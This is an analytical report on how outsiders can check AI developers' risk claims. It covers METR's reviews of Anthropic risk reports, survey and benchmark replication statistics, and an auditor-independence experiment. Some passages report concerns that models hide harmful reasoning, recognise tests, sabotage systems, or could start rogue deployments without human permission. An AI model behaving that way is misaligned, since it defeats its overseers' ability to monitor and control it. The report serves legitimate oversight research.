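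When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that its version of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, was saturated and could no longer rule out dangerous ability. According to Stein-Perlman, its report on Claude 4 didn't repeat this warning and stated only that the models scored below the threshold. A reader of the later report would have taken the result as reassurance, although Anthropic had already judged that the test couldn't provide any.

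The reports of late 2026 answer part of the criticism. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra above its Critical threshold, and Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above its threshold for known weapons, though this may be only because the results had become too strong to explain away. Anthropic also explained why it discounted the high manipulation score, giving more explanation than Stein-Perlman found in 2025.

The same problem can return at the next threshold. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare experts needed for a new weapon. Like the judgements of 2025, this one depends on how the company weighs results that outsiders see only in part. A reader of the system card can see whether Anthropic gives a reason, but can't check whether the reason is good without access to the underlying evidence, as METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

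## What did an outside review of one company's report find?

METR compared one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, released in February 2026, with the unpublished evidence behind it. In that section, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest model at the time, could automate research and development. AI that did the work of whole research teams, especially in AI, might speed up progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or might give dangerous influence to systems with their own goals. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe "very low", reasoning that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research. METR agreed with the rating but found the argument for it inadequate.

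### A judgement that rested on sixteen people

Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to settle the question. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of AI research tasks. On another set, it scored 0.613. The test's designer had chosen 0.6 as the score below which a model was clearly not equivalent to an entry-level researcher, so the test could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to one. Anthropic's charts appeared to show its models progressing steadily, but the company had low confidence in them.

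That left a survey of 16 technical staff, which METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, identified as the main basis for Anthropic's judgement. The survey asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools and scaffolding (another word for the harness) could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. This was a cautious question, since a model that can't replace a beginner is presumably a long way from replacing everybody. Anthropic summed up the answers in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

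METR found that five of the sixteen had at first chosen an answer other than "unlikely within 3 months". Anthropic messaged those five directly to ask for clarification, but did not follow up with the eleven whose answers implied less risk. By Anthropic's account, the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more doubtful about the model on reflection. Four ended up choosing "unlikely within 3 months". The fifth never directly answered the question. Anthropic counted this as a no and told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different".

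METR proposed a more accurate sentence, which said that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. Anthropic had described the first round of answers in the system card for Opus 4.6, along with its reasons for discounting them and a warning that such assessments would become more ambiguous. But the Risk Report gave only the final count, so a director who read only that report would not have known that nearly a third of those surveyed first gave a different answer.

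Even a true unanimous "no" would have been weak evidence, because the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All sixteen people could have put the chance at 40% and Anthropic would have got the same result. Anthropic's case for very low risk relied on the model lacking the ability, although a 40% chance of the ability is not a 40% chance of catastrophe. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

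The sample was also small. Sixteen people chosen at random would all say no about 5% of the time even if 17% of their colleagues would say yes (the one-sided 95% limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/16)). Anthropic also did not choose the 16 at random, although it included people from infrastructure roles as well as researchers to make the group more representative.

METR's remaining complaints were about the survey's wording and respondents. Anthropic had titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that their answers were a main input to ruling ASL-4 in or out. ASL-4 is a stricter level of safeguards than the model then had. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could anchor people towards understating what the model could do. It also doubted that staff could judge such capabilities well,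 based on its experience running randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. It was especially sceptical of guesses about the upper limit of a model that people had hardly used.

Two of these faults, the wording and the choice of whom to ask again, would tend to slant the result downward. The small sample makes the result noisy, and poor judgement by staff could push it either way.

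### Asking only one side again

The follow-up could slant the count without any dishonesty. Suppose one respondent in five changes their answer when asked again, whatever they said first. Five start with a high answer, meaning that the model might soon replace a beginner, and eleven start with a low one.

| Who is asked again | High answers afterwards, on average |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 |
| Only the five with high answers | 4 |
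| All sixteen | 6.2 |
| Only the eleven with low answers | 7.2 |

When only the five who gave high answers are asked, an average of one switches to a low answer, and nobody can switch from low to high. When all sixteen are asked, an average of one still switches down, but 2.2 of the other eleven switch up. Repeating the one-sided check would make the error worse. After five rounds of asking only those who still gave a high answer, an average of just 1.6 high answers would remain.

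Whether 4 is the wrong count depends on why people change their minds. If their second answers are more considered, 6.2 is the best estimate of what the staff think. If they are wavering, their second answers are no better than their first, and the count should stay at 5. The one-sided count of 4 is right only if every low answer was already sound.

Anthropic's explanation gives some support to that last possibility. A person who pictures too easy a threshold will tend to answer too high, and a person who gives a low answer about an easy threshold would also give a low answer about a hard one. So this mistake should show up mainly among the high answers. The real respondents also changed their answers far more often than those in the hypothetical. If each of five people had a one-in-five chance of switching, four or more would switch less than 1% of the time. Something more than ordinary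 wavering moved them, and a misread question and pressure from the follow-up are both good candidates.

But some of the eleven may have pictured too *hard* a threshold, and reflection can make people more impressed by a model as well as less. A single upward revision would have made "none of the participants" false. If each of the eleven had even a 5% chance of revising their answer upward, the chance that at least one would have done so is 43%. Anthropic could have checked by messaging all eleven.

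Querying only the high answers tells us little about anyone's motives, because those answers are the alarming ones and a company worried about missing a danger would look into them first. People can also check selectively without bad motives when they look harder for mistakes in results they didn't expect.

### What METR accepted

METR classed the one-sided follow-up as a minor issue. It saw no reason to think the messages had put strong pressure on the five employees, although it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. It also found Anthropic's published account of the survey and of its progress charts generally consistent with what the company had told it privately. The miscounted answer was the only significant fault METR found in how Anthropic presented the evidence. METR expected the company to correct that wording and to restore the word "modest", which was in the survey's description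 of scaffolding improvements but missing from the report.

METR had larger objections to the reasoning. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it. It also thought that ruling out *full* automation was not enough, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only set the direction. There was a hint of this in the staff survey, where respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, a doubling.

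METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report.

That evidence comes too late for a principal who must decide before release. Months of uneventful public use can reassure a reviewer in May, but a board deciding in February whether to release a model has to rely on what the company can show it then.

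### The terms of the review

The review began on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement. The supplement contained an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring whether research was speeding up, the survey questions and details of the follow-ups. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April.

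METR recommends that readers use the original version, which covers the report as METR received it. For the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would make the expected corrections and left out the two issues they would resolve. In the original executive summary, METR notes a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence, while in the updated one it has no issues with the presentation. The updated version mentions the miscounted answer only in a footnote and the appendix.

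A non-disclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information and to veto publication, but the company did neither. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Even an unused veto can affect what the public learns, because a harsh review might never appear. But here METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so readers would have had good reason to be suspicious if nothing had been published.

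### Two earlier reviews

METR had already reviewed two Anthropic reports on *sabotage*, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), METR read redacted and unredacted drafts about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. It found the evidence clearly presented and reasonably complete, and thought the redactions were justified on balance. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that this didn't cover simple reasoning about harmful goals, which the tests might not make obvious. METR still agreed that the risk was low.

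In March 2026, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR five passages it had removed from the public report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's chief concern this time was that the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence about its behaviour. METR also knew of some mildly bad behaviour that Anthropic had missed in its assessment, and suspected there was more. It accepted Anthropic's risk rating of "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

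METR accepted the conclusion all three times, and relied more on evidence from outside the report each time. The conclusions may have been right, but three agreements are too few to tell how often METR would object to a wrong one, especially since METR depends on developers for access.

METR also acknowledged after the October 2025 review that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. For example, METR learned about the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic told them. A company that wanted to hide the problem could have sent a summary in which all five employees had clearly changed their minds, and METR would have had little chance of noticing because it never saw the messages themselves.

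### The August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which covers events up to 15 July, changed several of February's judgements and rules. Anthropic raised its rating for harm caused by misaligned models from very low to low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because recent incidents had made it less certain.

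The August report also corrected the February one. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons were not running on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic searched the records and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it had not considered these platforms in the February report, and it now says the risk its models posed then was low rather than very low. METR had not reviewed the February chapters on chemical and biological weapons. It might well have missed the gap anyway, because Anthropic discovered it only after publishing that report, and a reviewer who relies on a company's own account is unlikely to find problems the company doesn't know about.

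Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for automated research. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a model now meets the threshold if it speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The new threshold at least addresses acceleration, which METR had criticised the February argument for leaving out. Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

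Anthropic also had its own model, Mythos 5, review the chapter on misalignment, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes. It found the chapter largely faithful but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. This was not an outside review, as the model acknowledged.

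Nobody outside the company had reviewed the report when it came out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, had the power to request an outside review but had not used it, and urges the trustees to request one next time.

### The reviews that followed

Two reviews appeared in the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment of the misalignment chapter, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. They described their review as relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic again had a veto but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote in a heading that METR questioned the methods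 but affirmed that the risk was low.

By then the terms for later work had changed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools, and that METR could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

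The chapter on automated research got a much deeper examination. METR spent 11 weeks on it, using a private version of the report, internal test scores and interviews with staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, although the company had said they hadn't.

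METR estimated that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is a doubling, so the true rate could be above or below it. The estimate is also for October, while Anthropic's statement concerned July, so it casts doubt on the August judgement but does not show it to be false. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as saying that the threshold appears to have been crossed already.

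The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports staff opinion, from informal polls and interviews in which users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR's doubts in May about staff judgement apply equally to this figure, even though this time the staff's judgement makes the models look stronger. The benchmark scores are firmer evidence. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, its models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

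METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that estimate, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

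## What can independent replication detect?

METR's reviews judged evidence that Anthropic had produced and selected. In an independent replication, people who do not answer to the report's author repeat the test or its analysis and get their own result. This can expose a slant even when every number in the report is accurate, but only if the replicators change the choice that caused the slant.

| Check | What it can find | What it will miss |
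|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score from the original transcripts | Grading mistakes, a flattering scoring rule, runs left out of the score | Weak elicitation, lucky runs, faulty questions |
| Run the same test again | Lucky runs, a change of model version, faults in the original setup | Every choice that the rerun copies |
| Design a new test of the same ability | A favourable choice of tests, contamination, scores that mean little in practice | Any weakness that both tests share |

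In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two problems from the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains how it corrected the scores. One fault was in the grading software, so Epoch AI could regrade the models' existing answers. The other was in the problem's wording, which made the old answers unusable. Epoch AI had to give the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10%, and only two solved it.

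Larger faults remained. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a new version, released by Epoch AI in June 2026, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A careful rerun of the old version would have used the same faulty problems and confirmed the wrong scores.

Recomputing a score requires the transcripts, and readers of a launch announcement don't have them. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared snapshots of the launch page for GPT-6 Astra. The page's score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on one test fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. Nobody could tell from the page which figure was right. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and later 99.99%. OpenAI told Fortune that it always verifies results before publication and that adjustments between draft and final version are normal. The Astra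 figures roughly match ARC Prize's scores for the highest effort setting and for the best of all settings, so OpenAI may have changed only how it chose which run to quote.

### What a faithful rerun cancels out

A reported value is the true value plus slant plus noise. If a rerun copies the original method exactly, both results contain the same slant, and it disappears when the checker subtracts one from the other:

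original − rerun = noise in the original − noise in the rerun

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of tasks with a good prompt, but only 41% with the developer's poor prompt. An outsider who reruns the test with the developer's prompt gets 39%. The two scores agree, but both are about 20 points too low. A board told that outsiders have replicated the result will trust it more, although the rerun did not test whether the prompt was good.

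With a different method, the slants no longer cancel:

original − new result = (slant in the original − slant in the new result) + difference in noise

If a replication's result differs from the original by more than chance would explain, and both tests measure the same thing, then at least one of the results is biased, but the gap doesn't show which. The Decoder reports an early example, in which the researcher Alejandro Cuadron tested OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. He got 30%, against the 48.9% that OpenAI had claimed. Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 came first in his tests with 53%, possibly because that model had helped to develop the test procedure. OpenAI's setup may have inflated o1's score, or Cuadron's may have lowered it.

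An outsider could therefore run both setups. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that, for every benchmark score in a model release, an outside auditor test the model with the company's own tools and with a standard harness, then publish both scores. ARC Prize's two scores for Astra are an example of what readers would get, and the gap between them measures how much the harness affects the result.

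The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, treats reviewing a test's design as a separate job from rerunning the test. A design reviewer can see that a test is too easy to give any warning, but can't catch mistakes that appear only when somebody runs it. The Forum adds that assessors usually rerun only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. That is a sensible use of limited time, but close to a threshold even small discrepancies matter, and they are hard to detect.

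### How many tasks it takes

Suppose two independent runs use *n* tasks each, the true success rate is near *p*, and the checker wants to detect a gap of *d*. The usual formula for the number of tasks is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Detecting a 5-point gap between scores near 50% therefore takes 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 tasks in each run, and few benchmarks have that many.

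| Tasks in each run | Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 48 (private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, old version) | 29 points |
| 290 (the rest of its private problems) | 12 points |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 9 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points |
| 9,800 | 2 points |

With 500 tasks, a rerun would find a statistically significant difference only about a third of the time if the true gap were 5 points. A finding of no significant difference is therefore weak reassurance unless the report also gives the smallest difference the rerun could have detected.

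Even when two runs get the same score, their results on individual problems can differ a lot. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the 48 problems. The model solved six problems in each run, but only four of them in both.

A checker who has the original run's result for each task can detect a gap with fewer tasks. When both runs use the same tasks, only the tasks on which they disagree contribute to a gap between their scores. If they disagree on 20% of tasks, the checker needs about 630 tasks to detect a 5-point gap, instead of 1,570 without the per-task results. A percentage on a launch page isn't enough for this comparison because it doesn't show which tasks the model solved.

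Missing tasks also make scores harder to compare. The Decoder reports that OpenAI could run only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, and that it blamed "infrastructure challenges". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could mean anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how the model would have done on the missing 23.

### Which way do the gaps point?

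Comparisons that are too small to be conclusive individually can still be informative when combined. If neither side's results are slanted, the developer's figure should be higher in about half of the comparisons. If it is higher in 15 of 20 independent comparisons, a two-sided *sign test* gives *p* ≈ 0.04, meaning that a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time if neither side's results were slanted. If it is higher in 14 of 20, *p* ≈ 0.12.

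The sign test ignores the size of each gap, so it can detect a consistent slant even when no single gap is significant. But it needs more comparisons than most checkers have. In Epoch AI's eight comparisons on GPQA Diamond, the reported figure was higher in six, which gives *p* = 0.29. Seven would have given 0.07, so the result would have been significant at the 5% level only if all eight had been higher. If developers' figures were higher 75% of the time, a test with 20 comparisons would still fail to detect the slant nearly 40% of the time.

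The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, but in practice they often share a model, a harness or a set of questions. Suppose the 20 comparisons cover four developers with five benchmarks each, and an outsider's harness happens to suit or hinder each developer's model in the same way every time. The 20 comparisons are then equivalent to only four coin tosses. A 15–5 split means that three developers came out higher and one lower, and chance produces a split at least that uneven 63% of the time, so a result that seemed suggestive is no evidence of slant.

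Shared tools make this a practical problem. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes testing every model with one harness inside a framework called Harbor. CAIS found several faults in Harbor during its first large runs and contributed fixes. Any other tester who used Harbor before then could have had the same faults in every result. The SWE-bench team likewise reran the current generation of models with a single small harness in February 2026. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed this because developers had not reported the scores themselves. Using a single harness makes the models easier to compare, but it also means that the gaps between those scores and the developers' own are not independent of one another.

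Replication can also miss a fault that the developer's and the outsider's tests share. OpenAI warns in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated. Contamination raises the score whoever runs the test, so the developer's and the outsider's scores will agree and both be too high.

A cautious checker would use several harnesses and count each developer once, according to whether its figures were higher on average than the replicated ones. But there are only a handful of large developers, so the sign test would have very few data points. The test is more useful to a body that collects comparisons over several years than to a board with a single report.

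### Why o3 scored lower in outside hands

In December 2024, OpenAI said its o3 model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath. In the best-known rerun of a developer's claim, Epoch AI tested the released model the following April and got about 10%. If OpenAI used the 180 problems that existed in December, the gap is about four standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

Several innocent explanations remain. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing power during the test, or a different set of problems, since Epoch AI had used a later set of 290. The model had also changed. ARC Prize had tested an early version of o3. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes it as saying that the public o3 was "a different model" tuned for chat and products, and that every released version used less computing power than the early one.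 OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use.

ARC Prize's results make the change of model a plausible cause. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 also did significantly worse than the December version on ARC Prize's reasoning tests, which are unrelated to FrontierMath.

OpenAI had partly disclosed the conditions. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said during the launch that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". The published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, but the higher one became the headline. Epoch AI's rerun showed that customers would not get the performance that OpenAI had advertised. It could not show how much of the gap came from each cause, because the model, the harness, the computing budget and the problems might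 all have differed. To separate these causes, somebody would have had to start with the December model and change one factor at a time.

The case also raised a suspicion that a rerun can't address. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, so its models might have an unfair advantage. Epoch AI can check this by comparing results on problems OpenAI has and hasn't seen. In the hardest tier, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of its two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. If access made no difference, we would expect about 3.3 of the eight to come from that group. The result gives no sign of an advantage, although eight problems are too few to rule one out.

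### An accurate score on favourable tests

The clearest case of independent replication from 2026 combines a rerun with new tests. In April the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI ran the model on chips it rented or owned, using the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond to check its setup (CAISI, 2026).

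So the score was accurate. The impression that DeepSeek's report gave of the model's overall standing did not survive CAISI's other tests. On DeepSeek's data, V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's nine benchmarks it resembled GPT-5, which was about eight months old. A comparison with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the models that V4 seemed to match, shows where the difference arose:

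| Test | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% |

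The last three tests do not appear in DeepSeek's report, and the questions for PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are not public. A checker who reran only DeepSeek's own tests would have missed all three large gaps.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick tests because V4 had failed them. Several explanations remain. DeepSeek may have chosen flattering tests, its training may have prepared the model for popular public ones, or V4 may simply be better at mathematics than at hacking. CAISI's setup could also have held the model back on long tasks, since it used one simple harness and a fixed budget for every model. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'. The eight-month figure also depends on giving five fields equal weight, and an official who cares mainly about mathematics would see almost no lag.

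A new test can also reveal that a score means less than readers assume. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked software maintainers whether they would accept code changes that AI agents had written and that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for the inconsistency of such decisions. On that basis, a score of 60% might mean acceptable code for about 30% of the tasks. Rerunning the automatic tests would not have revealed this problem. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of better work, because they had no chance to revise their code after feedback, as a human programmer would. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025.

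### When outsiders cannot get the model

An outsider can't rerun a test without the model that the developer tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how safeguards interfered with replication for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the private questions for 30 days. Because of refusals, Vals AI got two scores on GPQA Diamond: 93.18% with an older model's answers filling the gaps and 55.56% without them. An outsider couldn't use either score to confirm or refute a claim about what Fable 5 itself knew.

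Developers can solve this by giving evaluators the unrestricted model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did so for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared unpublished information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

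METR assessed afresh whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not check any single company's report. It used its own tests, information from the companies, public documents and an exercise in which testers embedded at Anthropic probed the company's defences. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

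The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. But they kept a good deal of control over the evidence:

- Each company approved which of its unpublished information METR could disclose, and could remove or anonymise the rest.
- METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Some details that supported its main claims disappeared without a note.
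- Until it had approved the release of any information, a company could leave the project without anyone announcing it.

The right to withdraw silently is the most troubling for a reader checking for slant. If a company with bad results had withdrawn, the report would look the same as if the company had never taken part. METR names the four participants that remained, but a reader who doesn't know which companies started can't tell whether any withdrew.

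METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Dropping weak claims is good practice if an author applies the same standard to flattering ones. METR doesn't say whether it did. If it didn't, the report leans in the companies' favour even though they never edited it. METR stands by its conclusions and describes the exercise as a pilot that was not designed to provide robust accountability.

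A fresh assessment like this can find risks that no company has reported. It is less useful for finding slant in a particular document, because METR asked a different question from the companies and combined evidence from all four. Outsiders also can't replicate much of it, since they can't see the internal models or most of the information behind the conclusions.

### What evaluators should keep and share

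In July 2026 government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union agreed on a first set of recommendations for outside evaluators. They belong to a network founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and they met in Seoul, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The recommendations, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, would give a later checker much of what the cases above lacked. Evaluators should keep:

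- full logs of what the model received, what it wrote and how the software around it responded
- the logs of any AI model that graded the answers
- the version of the model, the company that served it, the exact version of the test code and all the settings
- a record of which settings they tried, which they discarded and why

The record of discarded settings matters most for detecting slant, because it shows whether a score was the best of two setups or of fifty. The network also recommends choosing the setup on one part of the test and measuring the final score on another part, typically 20–30% of the tasks. This removes the gain from picking a lucky setup, but on a 500-task benchmark the final score would be based on only 100 to 150 tasks, and comparing two such runs would reliably detect only gaps of about 16 to 20 points. The network acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb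 and that the number of tasks matters more.

One recommendation could make replications agree with developers' scores too often. The network advises evaluators to check early results against the developer's published scores and investigate substantial discrepancies. This check can catch a badly configured model, which may do worse without anyone noticing, and CAISI used the same kind of check on DeepSeek V4. But an evaluator who looks for mistakes only when the scores differ will miss the mistakes that make them match. Anthropic's one-sided survey follow-up had the same flaw. Evaluators can guard against it by looking equally hard for errors in some of the results that match, and by publishing the score they had before investigating.

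The network's document covers automated tests and leaves the interpretation of results, and many issues specific to testing agents, to other guidance. It focuses on what evaluators should record, while a companion post by Canada's AI safety institute, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, covers what they should disclose. The post recommends that evaluators disclose by default the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. It says they should withhold dangerous material, methods for defeating safeguards, and questions that could leak into training data. They can share more with governments and other trusted bodies than with the public, and give developers the details they need to fix a fault.

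Evaluators could publish a pass or fail for every task under a code number without revealing the questions or answers. An outsider with access to the same test could then compare two runs task by task and detect a 5-point gap with perhaps 630 tasks, instead of the 1,570 needed when comparing only overall scores.

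## When is the checker independent enough to be believed?

Rerunning an evaluation can expose a slanted score, but only if the people who rerun it will publish a result that somebody powerful doesn't want. Some of the best evidence on what makes outside checkers honest comes from a two-year experiment on private auditors who measure pollution from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

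Since 1996, Gujarat has required yearly audits from plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who sends the readings to the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for a false report, and no audit firm could keep the same plant for more than three years in a row, but in practice auditors worked with very little oversight. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the samples.

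The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a fee from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits *backchecks*.
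- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked less suspicious than a very low reading. The new system made auditors 23 percentage points less likely to report false compliance, a fall of about 80%. The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

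Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. A board or government deciding whether to believe a checker should probably look less at the checker's reputation and more at the terms of its contract.

A simple inequality explains why the old penalties had failed. A false report pays if

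*G* > *c* × *L*

where *G* is what the auditor gains from it, *c* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is the loss that follows. Gujarat threatened auditors with a large *L*, but *c* was close to zero, so the threat meant little. With a 20% chance of detection, a loss five times the gain is enough to make a false report a bad bet.

Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found separate, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with backchecks, and without backchecks a plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor.

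### What could carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund, and someone else could hire the evaluators. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic as saying that, in the long term, "funding should come from pooled or government sources".

Random assignment is harder for AI because few organisations can test an advanced model's hacking or biology capabilities, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. But the lottery mattered mainly because it stopped plants from choosing a lenient auditor or dismissing a strict one. A list of three or four qualified evaluators could prevent this too, if someone other than the developer chose from it and the developer had to give the chosen evaluator access. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* notes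 that AI companies can currently limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

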